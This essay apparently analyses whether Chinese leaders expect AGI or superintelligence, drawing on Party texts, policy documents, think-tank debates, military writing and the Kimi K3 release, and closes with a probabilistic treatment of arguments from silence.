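Leaders who expected AGI and wanted to get it first might hide the fact. Chan replies that officials use the ambiguous term 通用人工智能 openly, in several local governments' policies and in the 2023 Politburo readout. In January 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry published a research report that explicitly discusses AGI, and state-run institutes in Beijing and Chongqing have the term in their names. Chan adds that a government trying to conceal its interest would probably stop company heads from talking about AGI so often.

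Part of this reply conflicts with Chan's argument elsewhere in the essay that the few official texts containing 通用人工智能 seem to mean something closer to "general-purpose AI". If so, officials' use of the term tells us little about how open they would be about AGI in the strong sense. His stronger examples are Zhu's institute, which publicly pursues AGI in the strong sense, and the company heads, whom the authorities could easily silence. These examples make it unlikely that Beijing treats the whole subject as a secret. They are weaker evidence about what the leaders expect, because a government can let Alibaba's chief executive forecast superintelligence without endorsing or rejecting the forecast.

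Chan therefore gives more weight to actions than to words. He would take notice if Beijing rushed to import as many advanced Nvidia chips as possible, took over the data centres of companies like Alibaba and Tencent to pool their computing power, or switched from promoting open-source models to closing them.

### Money, chips and licences

The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's April 2025 debate had already looked at some of the same behaviour, and thought the government was spending far too little, and too widely, for a country trying to build AGI. An "AI megaproject" from the years before ChatGPT cost about $300 million and turned into dozens of small research grants. The industry ministry later offered funding for 通用人工智能, but the projects it described called for data centres with just 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

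In January 2025 the Bank of China announced one trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. The Skeptic compared this with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, the American project to build data centres for OpenAI. The Chinese money was also meant to cover robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing, and risk-averse state banks would manage it.

The Skeptic argues that China had enough chips for large clusters despite American export controls, but that no one there believed in AGI strongly enough to bring them together. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 alone, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000. Companies and local governments had spread them over many small sites, many of which stood underused. This is the Skeptic's best argument, because it distinguishes what China could not do from what it chose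 not to do. But the total is an estimate, and because the chips vary in quality, the count may greatly overstate how useful they are.

Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 and then waited months for a licence to release it to the public. The Skeptic also cites this delay, arguing that a government that thought every month counted would hardly have made Baidu wait. But the licence governed public release, and Baidu's researchers could go on training models in the meantime. The delay is therefore clearer evidence that the government feared what chatbots might tell Chinese citizens than that it was relaxed about AGI.

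Almost all of this is evidence about ministries, banks and companies. The closest thing to a statement from the top leadership is Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's remark that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to calm the Americans, and a leader who was racing might well say the same thing.

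ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, and found no centralized push toward AGI, but warned that this could change. A year later, Transformer still found no concerted move to centralize computing power, which it regards as necessary for any serious state-led effort.

### The paper on race rhetoric

Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a related argument in June 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper on the American story of a race with China for global dominance through AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes it at length. The strong version of the story assumes that AI can speed up AI research, and that past a certain point the leader can keep its advantage forever. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote, but he found that almost only Westerners promote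 this version, and that it misdescribes how people in China talk about AI and develop it.

He thought it plausible that AI might at some point let the leading country turn its lead into a lasting global advantage, and he did not conclude that the story's premises were false. But he expected some of those involved to keep regarding this possibility as fantasy until much later. That suggests how the leaders' silence could be sincere. They lead a large country with many urgent problems, the claims about superintelligence sound like science fiction, and nothing has yet forced them to take a view. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers in general to react like this while superintelligence remains theoretical. One convincing demonstration could quickly end this kind of disbelief.

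All these works rely on public evidence, and none of it covers the defence sector, where a secret programme would most likely be. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China does not obviously seem to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public".

### What the lack of a race can show

Most of these authors set out to answer an American claim that China is racing to AGI, and they answer it well. But a government can believe in AGI and still not race for it. It has a strong reason to race if it thinks that AGI is near, that the first country to build it will gain lasting power, and that it has a decent chance of being first. If it doubts any one of these, a crash programme makes much less sense. So the lack of a race suggests that Chinese leaders doubt at least one of them, but it doesn't show which.

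Leaders might doubt only China's chances of building AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese labs would be unwise to stake everything on scaling. Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. *China is running multiple AI races*, from Chan's newsletter High Capacity, attributes this partly to the constraints on the industry and partly to Beijing's priorities. Officials might promote applications because China is strong in them, whatever they thought about AGI.

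Chan's explanations also don't apply equally to the four beliefs that people often conflate: that such AI is possible, that it is near, that it brings lasting power, and that it could escape control. Doubt about scaling is a reason to think AGI is not near, and confidence in catching up is a reason to think that being first doesn't bring lasting power. The comparison with electricity may mean that leaders think AI will never match people, or that they think it will but expect society to absorb it as it absorbed earlier inventions.

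None of the three explanations gives leaders a reason to think AGI impossible. Zhu doubts that scaling will work, yet runs an institute devoted to AGI. The explanations also don't address whether AI could escape human control, so a leader could accept everything Chan attributes to Chinese policymakers and still fear that someone will eventually build a machine that people can't switch off.

Some direct evidence on whether China's political class thinks AGI is near comes from well below the top leadership. At the legislature's annual session in 2023, some delegates called for an AGI moonshot. A year later, most saw AGI as a distant goal with little connection to China's economic situation, according to a ChinaTalk report quoted in Rinehart's *China's AI Strategy* (2025). The delegates don't decide AI policy, but they tend to be alert to what the leadership wants to hear, so their change of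 tone after a year of ChatGPT slightly supports the sceptical reading.

### Catching up fast

In spring 2025 Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel in Washington why AI had not already done more to destabilize relations between the United States and China. He said that if he were Xi and had listened to the American labs, he would find even a narrow American lead nearly intolerable. Rinehart, who reports the exchange, answers that Chinese policymakers care much more about spreading AI through the economy than about AGI.

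Xi's calm could equally well come from confidence that China can catch up, even if he expects AGI. A vice premier who thought American labs would build AGI in 2029 and Chinese labs in 2030 would want domestic chips, plenty of engineers, good relations with the companies and an economy ready to use the technology. He would see no need to spend a fortune to get there a year sooner, and would have every reason to let the Americans pay for the failed experiments. His policies would look much like those of a colleague who expected AGI in 2060, so the adoption targets, the support for open-source models and the absence of a crash programme don't show which of these views leaders hold.

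Some people take superintelligence seriously but doubt that reaching it first would be decisive. In January 2026 a writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that if American labs achieve superintelligence, Chinese labs will probably be well placed to follow closely. The United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. The writer expresses no scepticism about AI itself.

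Whether the American lead would be decisive depends on how fast AI improves at the critical moment. Suppose Chinese labs stay exactly six months behind and AI's capability, on some scale, doubles every six months. The American systems are then always twice as capable as the Chinese ones. If AI takes over AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month delay contains six doublings, so the American systems become 64 (2⁶) times as capable. Amadori and colleagues describe a harsher version in which the follower never catches up, because the leader's better AI also does better research, which lengthens the delay.

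A leader who feels safe in second place therefore either doubts that AI will improve itself so quickly, doubts that a large technical lead turns into power before the follower catches up, or has never considered the question. Electric vehicles and the internet are poor guides here because they don't design their own successors. There is also little evidence that China's leaders do feel safe in second place. Chan's examples are scientists speaking at a university summit, and their remarks are weak evidence of what the Politburo Standing Committee believes.

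### After Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* essay

Chan's essay appeared a few weeks before the 15th Five-Year Plan, five months before Xi spoke in Shanghai and nine months before Qing Yuan's warning. His central observation has held up, because no top text has made AGI a national target. Transformer reads the plan's cautious wording on general AI as a sign that the government has not committed to any particular approach. Its article draws on a follow-up paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors.

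Xi's comparison of AI with earlier inventions is the best support so far for the third explanation. Qing Yuan departed from that comparison in November, in an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, that describes a threat to human survival. Chan had written that Chinese policymakers seem not to treat AI as "an existential rupture in human history". Given *Qiushi*'s rank, the essay doesn't refute his claim about policymakers, but his description no longer fits official writing as a whole.

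His remarks on timing hold up better. He wrote that official statements generally don't convey any expectation that AGI is imminent, and Qing Yuan's warning doesn't contradict this because it gives no date.

Both texts are also consistent with the claim that China lacks a winner-take-all view, since Xi presented AI as a public good and Qing Yuan presented its dangers as common to all countries. This is weak evidence, because a government that privately hoped to dominate would have the same reasons to say these things in public. Qing Yuan's essay also makes the fast-follower explanation harder to defend. An intelligence explosion could make it unsafe to come second, so anyone in Beijing who believes in one has less reason to feel relaxed about an American lead, though Qing Yuan does not draw that conclusion.

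Xi's call to forestall loss of control does not affect Chan's three explanations, because none of them concerned control. But it does make the ChinaTalk Skeptic's claim that nobody in the leadership compound is "feeling the AGI" look dated. Xi may have had much less than AGI in mind, but he now worries in public about a danger that the Skeptic's account of Beijing left out.

Rendall and colleagues restated the case in autumn 2026. Their agreement adds less support than it might seem to, because all the works they cite to show that China isn't racing, including ChinaTalk's debate, predate Xi's speech.

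The result of one of Chan's own tests has become less clear. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the Shanghai conference, notes that Xi again emphasized open source and that the heads of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to close their models. But it also notes press reports that Beijing was considering limits on the export of advanced Chinese models. Such limits would be a step toward the closed approach that Chan said would make him take notice. However, a government might restrict exports just to keep valuable technology from foreign competitors, so the limits alone would not show that leaders had come to expect AGI.

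## The case that leaders take general intelligence seriously anyway

Other readers of the same documents think Beijing has been fairly open about AGI, and that foreigners miss it because they mistranslate the term or look for American phrases. On this view, the leadership already treats general intelligence as attainable and important. The top texts give it only a clause because they leave the detail to ministries, cities and research institutes, which have produced plenty of it.

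William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown's CSET hold this view most firmly. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) write in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China and the United States are racing to build AGI, and that China's national government shares this goal with its companies and institutes. They define AGI as intelligence that matches or exceeds human skill at most cognitive operations, so they don't just mean versatile chatbots.

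### A name for the same idea

Hannas and Chang begin by arguing that 通用人工智能 is simply the Chinese name for AGI, in origin and in everyday use. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularized the English term in the early 2000s. Hannas and Chang told Kuo that Goertzel later admitted he preferred the Chinese word order, literally "general artificial intelligence", but kept "AGI" because people might misconstrue "GAI". If Hannas and Chang are right, the Politburo is using the established name of a research goal when it tells officials to attach importance to 通用人工智能.

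A term's origin doesn't settle what later officials mean by it, and Hannas and Chang once read this one more loosely. In a 2022 CSET study with two colleagues, they examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the term referred to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human intelligence, equal it, or exceed it in some or all fields. They praised the Chinese word order for dropping the comparison with human minds. Both readings go beyond useful office software, but only the later one makes human-level ability part of the meaning.

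Translators at the same centre have not adopted the later reading. In January 2025 Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, gave a speech that CSET translated as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Yet Zhu says openly that he wants to build machines with human cognitive abilities. Translating a speaker's term as "general-purpose" can therefore hide their ambition, just as translating it as "AGI" can exaggerate it.

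The CSET researchers have shown that Chinese scientists commonly use 通用人工智能 to mean AGI. Officials who took the term from those scientists are therefore more likely to have meant something similar, though they could have adopted it without sharing the scientists' expectations.

### Johnson's argument from Party planning

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, Matthew Johnson argues that AGI moved from an implicit objective in 2017 to an explicit policy goal by 2025. He begins with the State Council's 2017 plan. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore AI's "uncharted zones" and seek disruptive breakthroughs. Cities and provinces then started programmes with general AI in their names, and in 2025 the industry ministry and the State Council brought the goal into national economic planning.

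Johnson also thinks Beijing pursues AI applications and AGI as parts of one programme, so he disagrees with people who infer from its interest in applications that it doesn't care about AGI. In his view, spreading AI through the economy brings growth and helps the Party justify its rule, while frontier research frees China from foreign suppliers and opens a path to AGI. If he is right, a target for adopting AI agents is not evidence against a belief in AGI.

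That is a fair point about logic, but Johnson's central documents don't support the rest of his argument. In June 2025 the industry ministry told officials to coordinate 通用大模型, "general large models", with models for particular industries. Johnson concludes that AGI had become part of the operating system of national industrial strategy, but the ministry meant large models with many uses, which companies were already selling. The AI Plus opinions of August 2025 don't mention AGI either. Johnson calls the capabilities in them "AGI-adjacent" and treats their milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 as confirmation that AGI is a goal of the leadership, although the milestones are for adopting AI and building an "intelligent economy".

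Johnson does something similar with Xi's speeches. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo session to 占领先机, which Johnson translates as "seize the decisive opportunity". The Chinese is closer to "get in early", and nothing in it corresponds to "decisive". Johnson calls the session a tacit endorsement of AGI, and says that the 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions although Xi did not use the term. But if a speech counts as evidence of AGI ambitions whether or not it mentions AGI, no speech could count against the claim. He also leaves out the top-level Party text that would have helped him most, the Politburo readout of April 2023.

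His local evidence is better. In May 2023, less than four weeks after that Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government published measures for "exploring new paths toward" 通用人工智能 through brain-inspired and embodied systems. (Embodied AI learns by acting in the physical world, usually through a robot.) The city would hardly need brain-inspired research if it wanted only better office software. But officials in Anhui and Inner Mongolia used the same term for competitions focused on applications, which drew more than 300 project teams and more than 120 enterprises. There it probably meant large models that local businesses could use. The frequency of 通用人工智能 in local policy is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese officials expect.

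### The term in the five-year plan

The five-year plan of March 2026 strengthens the case Johnson made earlier. Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan calls for exploring pathways toward 通用人工智能 and, in the next sentence, for promoting 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) alongside models for particular industries. If the first term only meant general-purpose models, the drafters had little reason to list the second separately. Qian thinks readers could safely take 通用人工智能 to mean "general-purpose AI" in 2017 but no longer can. The plan's wording is the best evidence in any top text that the leadership has formally endorsed work toward something like AGI.

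Lower levels of government also used similar wording before the 2026 plan mentioned "pathways". Beijing's city government wrote of "new paths" in 2023. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science, called for exploring general AI through multiple paths, according to a newspaper report that Hannas and colleagues cite. Officials and scientists who talk this way usually mean research that goes beyond large language models, so the plan's drafters may have meant that too. Qian finds other traces of scientists' ideas in the passage. In 2024 Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab described fusing generalist and specialist models as the way to AGI, and in a 2025 speech on AGI, Ya-qin Zhang of Tsinghua University discussed swarms of agents.

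Qian's most direct example of influence is Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025. Zheng thinks an AGI would sense its physical and social surroundings and learn to cope with them, not just process data. Three months after the lecture, he spoke at China's main AI conference about systems that break a goal into tasks, act, and use the results to improve themselves. The Politburo therefore chose to hear from someone who takes AGI seriously. But if Zheng made the case for AGI in his lecture, Xi's remarks as Xinhua published them show no sign that it persuaded him.

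Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", partly because AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. This seems about right. A government that pays people to explore a path to AGI must think it might work, so the clause is decent evidence that the leadership collectively regards AGI as possible. But it isn't evidence that anyone expects AGI before the plan ends in 2030.

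### The institute in Beijing

Zhu Songchun's institute is the clearest case of state support for AGI in the strong sense. Zhu returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, and founded it in 2020 with backing from Beijing's city government and the ministries of science and education. Its job is to develop "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans. ChatGPT was still two years away, so officials weren't copying the American enthusiasm that followed it. China's main funder of basic science has since published a 2025 guide for AGI research that includes a "humanlike cognitive learning framework".

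It is harder to say what the officials thought they were paying for. *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project in that city, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator", which had reached version 1.0 by October 2024. The developers say it models a virtual society of millions of people, so that governments can test policies, monitor how people move around a megacity and get early warning of trouble. An official responsible for public order might fund it for these uses even if they thought AGI was a century away.

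Hannas and colleagues would answer that the project is also a route to AGI, because the AI is supposed to grow more intelligent by learning from the society it helps to govern. The developers do plan this, but the study has little evidence that the officials who fund them expect it to work. The footnote to its statement that the national government shares the goal of AGI cites DeepSeek's description of itself and an earlier survey of research institutions. Qian adds that scientists at state-backed labs interpret the AI Plus programme creatively to justify research on AGI, so officials may have approved the practical applications and tolerated the work on AGI.

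Since 2020, ministries have backed an institute whose declared purpose is AGI. They probably would not have done so if leaders considered AGI a foreign fantasy.

Zhu's speech of January 2025, which CSET translated, also suggests why a government might want AGI without talking about it as Americans do. He argued that the race to general AI is a struggle over narrative even more than a technological competition. He said that belief in American superiority weakens other countries' confidence, makes their companies invest timidly and draws the world's capital to the United States. A leader who accepted this argument could be serious about AGI and still think that every forecast in American terms promotes American companies. No public evidence shows that Xi has accepted it.

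### Gao Wen in *People's Daily*

Gao Wen, the computer scientist who once briefed Xi, gave the most striking statement of this view in *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Party's main newspaper on February 24, 2025. The article ran in a series on studying Xi Jinping Thought, with a subtitle about deeply comprehending the general secretary's statements on AI. Gao was therefore explaining Xi's line as well as giving his own opinion, which gives the article more weight than an ordinary op-ed.

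Later in the Chinese text, which the website Laoyaoba reprinted, Gao writes that the world is passing from weak AI to strong AI. He says that large models have marked the beginning of 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence), and he expects them to remain the main direction of its development for the foreseeable future. In the longer term, he says, strong AI will disrupt everything, and whoever achieves the breakthrough first will hold 主导权, the leading role, in future development.

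This is close to what many American officials believe. It conflicts with Chan's impression that people in China are comfortable coming second, and with the view of Chinese advisers who expect today's methods to fall short.

But "whoever does X first will have Y" is a stock construction in Chinese official writing. Earlier in the article, Gao says that whoever takes the initiative in AI will have a greater voice on the international stage, and he quotes Xi as saying that whoever grasps the opportunities of big data and AI has the pulse of the times. Officials use such lines to encourage effort, so one of them is weak evidence that Gao believes in a permanent advantage. His recommendations are also conventional. He wants domestic chips, a national computing network, open-source models and more applications, from driving to medicine. He thinks openness speeds up research, but someone who expected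 the winner to take everything would probably hesitate to give the models away.

Gao quotes Xi calling AI a "strategic technology", a driver of industrial change and a chance that China must not miss. None of the quotations is about strong AI or AGI, and the sentences on those subjects are Gao's own. If Xi had said anything quotable about strong AI by then, an article devoted to his statements on AI would have been the natural place for it. Gao's access to Xi shows that the leadership has had the chance to hear the argument, and the editors' decision to print it shows that the argument is acceptable, but neither shows that Xi agrees with it.

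### The military's newspaper

Most public evidence about Chinese AI policy does not cover the armed forces, so a January 2025 article in *PLA Daily* is valuable. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote it, work at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the military's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

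Rong and Hu expect AGI to be disruptive mostly because it would speed up science and technology in general, and they reject the idea that it would merely improve existing weapons. They think it would favour the attacker, making a first strike the best defence and war more likely. They cite researchers who doubt that people could supervise a superintelligent AI, and ask whether humans could control AGI if it surpassed them. They end by telling readers to prepare for an enemy's surprise attack with AGI.

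Top Party texts don't mention "superintelligence", but officers at the country's leading military academy were discussing it in print. Their discussion is good evidence that the strategic arguments about AGI had reached China's military elite by early 2025.

The article is weaker evidence that the high command had accepted its ideas. It appeared in a forum for debate in the newspaper and poses many of its most dramatic points as questions. It also calls large language models a representative form of AGI, which suggests a less demanding idea of AGI than its talk of surpassing humans implies. An editor's afterword warns that people who think they have covered 90% of the road to general AI may find they have covered barely 10%. Chinese military writing on AI then turned mainly to practical matters such as procurement and using DeepSeek's models.

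### What Kimi K3 can prove

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). It is one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding. In *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode recorded that week, Aqib Zakaria said that the United States had seemed to be pulling further ahead until GLM 5.2, from the company formerly known as Zhipu, and then K3 came out.

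An article in The Wire China that summer cited the two models as evidence against the whole sceptical position. It argued that they shocked only people who had wrongly taken Beijing's interest in deploying AI as a sign that China is "not AGI-pilled". The article is right about the labs. K3 also weakens the ChinaTalk Skeptic's argument that nobody in China believed in AGI strongly enough to gather large numbers of chips, since Moonshot presumably had to do so.

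The models are much weaker evidence of what the Politburo believes. A start-up can build an excellent model because customers will pay for it, and a government can welcome that model for its own reasons without having any view on AGI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) suggests that Beijing needs impressive Chinese models because its bid to lead on AI governance would win little support without them. Xi gave his speech on governance in Shanghai the day after K3's release.

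The founders of Chinese AI companies are probably sincere about wanting to build AGI. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) mentions a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng privately told investors that he was devoted to building AGI, as he had already said in public. In the same article, Martin Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies believe in AGI more than most people suppose. He notes that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal, and that other labs talk on earnings calls about unleashing recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

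Johnson goes further and cites the forecast of superintelligence by Alibaba's chief executive as evidence that the Party-state sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. But a chief executive doesn't speak for the Party, and Alibaba sells the computing power that superintelligence would need. Johnson would reply that companies and the state are not so separate in China, since the state builds computing centres and sets standards while expecting companies to deliver the breakthroughs. This gives officials a stake in the labs' success and many occasions to hear their forecasts, but it doesn't show whether officials believe them.

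Matt Sheehan, whom Thompson also interviewed, says AI is now by far the technology China's leaders care about most, but he thinks they have not adopted the labs' outlook. In his view, Americans fit every new result into a story that ends in AGI, while China's political leaders judge the results without that ending in mind. His account is consistent with both K3 and the top texts, and it allows for the possibility that more results could change the leaders' minds.

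### General AI without superintelligence

Even if China's leaders take AGI seriously, the kind that Chinese scientists describe to them would give them little reason to talk about superintelligence. Qian finds that many of these scientists expect general intelligence to need a body and long experience of the physical world. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University imagines three stages, in which AI learns first from talking with people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally in the real one. Such progress depends on robots and factories, and is much slower than software that rewrites itself. A leader who believed in this kind of AGI would fund robotics and wait, and would be sincere in leaving superintelligence out of his speeches.

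Some evidence suggests that planners had faster change in mind. One aim of the 2017 plan was a "first mover advantage" (先发优势), which the 2022 CSET study connects with AI's projected ability to produce better versions of itself and so keep widening the leader's advantage. But the connection is the researchers' own, and planners want to be first in most industries because the first companies win customers and set standards.

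Qian's more troubling point is that Chinese labs can work on self-improvement without calling it that. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of its agents' work back into training, and reported that it had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, and the institute presented its work as a contribution to AI Plus. Searching documents for American vocabulary would miss both. An official reading the institute's account might also miss the self-improvement and see only another contribution to the adoption targets.

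That mistake was less likely by November 2026. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Qing Yuan wrote of "self-evolution" in the *Qiushi* essay published the same month.

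## The case that the silence shows little, with the reasoning in numbers

Suppose Xi became convinced tomorrow that superintelligence would arrive by 2036. The next government work report might still not mention it. If so, its absence from the last report is weak evidence that he doesn't believe this now. The argument is only that the top texts would look much the same whether or not leaders expected superintelligence, perhaps because of how the Party drafts them or because speculation is risky for officials. It doesn't depend on what Xi believes or on anyone hiding anything.

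### When historians accept an argument from silence

An argument from silence infers that something did not happen or does not exist because a source doesn't mention it. Scriptural Mormonism's *Gilbert J. Garraghan on the Argument from Silence* (2024) quotes a manual of historical method in which Garraghan notes that a writer may omit a fact out of ignorance, on purpose or through a lapse of memory. The argument therefore works only if the writer would have known the fact and recorded it.

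Chinese leaders meet the knowledge condition more easily than most historical writers, since a leader can hardly be unaware of his own firm expectation about AI, while a chronicler may not have heard about a battle. How much the silence shows therefore depends almost entirely on whether leaders who expected superintelligence would have mentioned it in these texts.

The French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos argued in *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898) that silence about a fact is conclusive only in a document "in which it would naturally be mentioned". They also warned that authorities keep many well-known facts out of print, including their own secret acts, and that silence of this kind "proves nothing". Their example is the myth of the good old days. A careless historian finds no document that records officials abusing their power or peasants complaining,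 and concludes that nobody was suffering.

Langlois and Seignobos accept an argument from silence when an author set out to record every fact of a certain kind and knew them all. The *Notitia dignitatum*, a late Roman register of offices, covered all the empire's provinces, so a province missing from it did not exist at the time. They also accept the argument when a fact would have been so striking that the author would have had to mention it. Gregory of Tours, a sixth-century bishop, described the lives of the Frankish kings, and he would have had to mention regular Frankish assemblies if there had been any.

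The five-year plan is the closest thing in Chinese politics to the Roman register. It sets out what the state wants officials to work on until 2030, so the absence of superintelligence from it is good evidence that the leadership has not made superintelligence a public goal. But the plan is not meant to list what leaders expect to happen.

Gregory's case makes the silence harder to dismiss. A leader who expected machines to far exceed the best human minds within ten years might find it almost impossible to picture China in 2035 without them. Yet the State Council's AI Plus opinions look ahead to that year without mentioning AGI. This is probably the best reason to think the silence is some evidence of what leaders believe. But Gregory wrote his own history, whereas many officials write and approve a State Council document, so an idea that preoccupies one leader may not appear in the final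 text.

### The calculation

Philosophers have restated the historians' conditions in terms of probability. Elliott Sober starts from the law of likelihood, the principle that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the observation does so. It is the probability of the observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the observation is not evidence for or against the claim.

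Sober applies this to missing fossils. Suppose, using invented numbers, that creatures intermediate between two species certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, and had a 50% chance of existing if they don't. Suppose also that fossil hunters have a 10% chance of finding such a creature if it existed. A find is then twice as likely if the species share an ancestor (10%) as if they don't (5%). Finding nothing is 90% likely if they do and 95% likely if they don't, so it is only slight evidence against a common ancestor.

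Timothy McGrew has used probabilities to analyse historians' arguments from silence. He thinks the most troublesome step is judging that the source would have mentioned the fact, and that a known cognitive bias affects this judgement.

For the Party texts, take the claim that China's top leaders expect superintelligence within ten years. All the percentages that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. An observer gives the claim a 20% chance before reading any Party texts. The observer thinks that leaders who expected superintelligence would leave it out of the top texts 70% of the time, and that leaders who didn't would leave it out 95% of the time. (The other 5% allows for leaders who mention it for some other reason, such as echoing an American negotiator.)

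In a hypothetical set of 1,000 leaderships, 200 expect superintelligence, and 140 of those stay silent about it. The other 800 don't expect it, and 760 of those stay silent. Of the 900 silent leaderships, 140, or about 16%, expect superintelligence. Silence therefore lowers the estimate by only about four percentage points, from 20% to 16%.

Open talk of superintelligence would have moved the estimate much further, from 20% to 60%, because it would have come from 60 believing leaderships and 40 unbelieving ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Econlib quotes, points out that the initial estimate is always the average of the estimates that each possible observation would lead to, weighted by how likely each observation is. Here silence occurs 90% of the time and leads to about 16%, while speech occurs 10% of the time and leads to 60%, which averages to 20%. If speech would have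 raised the estimate, silence has to lower it at least a little. The slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore strictly false, though nearly right with these numbers.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

0.25 × (0.70 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.18, which is a probability of about 16%

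Silence is evidence against a belief only to the extent that people who hold it would have been more likely to speak than people who don't. The calculations here assume that leaders who don't expect superintelligence stay silent 95% of the time. If leaders who do expect it would stay silent only 20% of the time, the ratio of the two rates falls to 0.20 ÷ 0.95, and silence lowers the estimated probability that leaders expect superintelligence from 20% to 5%. The table shows other cases, all using the same 95% rate.

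| Chance that believing leaders stay silent | Estimate after silence, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 70% | 4% | 16% | 42% |
| 50% | 3% | 12% | 34% |
| 20% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

Two analysts who start at 5% and 50% and agree on the 70% figure end up at 4% and 42%. They still disagree almost as much as before, so most of their disagreement must come from other evidence, such as chip purchases or what advisers say. If leaders who expected superintelligence were hiding that belief and stayed silent 99% of the time, the silence would even raise a 20% estimate, to about 21%.

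These inputs are guesses, because nobody can count past Politburos that expected superintelligence and see how many mentioned it. The calculation therefore cannot establish what Xi believes. But writing the guesses down lets other people dispute them. Anyone who cites the silence as proof of disbelief is also guessing how likely believers were to speak, usually without saying so.

### Ten texts that copy one formula

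A defender of the sceptical reading might answer that one silent text is weak evidence, but there are many of them. If each one multiplies the odds that leaders expect superintelligence by 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74, ten multiply the odds by about 0.05. The estimate then falls from 20% to about 1%, which looks like near-proof that leaders don't expect it.

This would be correct only if the texts were independent, meaning that, given what the leaders believe, one text's silence has no bearing on whether the next is silent. The texts are far from independent, because lower officials have to follow the centre's wording. When a drafter copies an approved formula that leaves out superintelligence, the copy leaves it out too, whatever the leaders think.

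The evidence from each further silent text depends on how likely it was to be silent *given that the earlier ones were*. Suppose that after the first silent text, each later one has a 98% chance of silence if leaders expect superintelligence and a 99% chance if they don't. Nine more silent texts then lower the estimated probability that leaders expect superintelligence from about 16% to about 14%, and most of the evidence came from the first text.

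Another text deserves more weight if different people wrote it, or if something had happened that gave believers a new reason to speak. The foreign ministry's answer to the question about Trump's new term seems to qualify, but it adds less than an unscripted answer from a vice premier would, because spokespeople are trained to repeat the existing line.

### When a text breaks the silence

Although *Qiushi* ranks below the top texts, Qing Yuan's warning there is still evidence about what leaders believe. Suppose leaders who expect superintelligence but keep it out of their own documents would allow such an essay 25% of the time, and leaders who don't expect it would allow one 10% of the time. The essay is then 2.5 times as likely if leaders privately expect superintelligence as if they don't.

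The essay would appear under 35 of the 140 silent believing leaderships and 76 of the 760 silent unbelieving ones. Believers make up 35 of those 111, so the estimate rises from about 16% to about 32%. A single lower-ranking essay more than reverses the effect of the silence. This is normal when speech is much rarer than silence, as in the fossil example.

The figure of 2.5 is a guess, like the others, and there are two reasons to think it is too high. *Qiushi* publishes many articles, and analysts noticed this essay because it contained a striking sentence. Even if no leader expects superintelligence, such a sentence is more likely to appear somewhere in a long run of issues than in an article picked in advance. The editors may also have been preparing readers for the Xi–Trump meeting that month.

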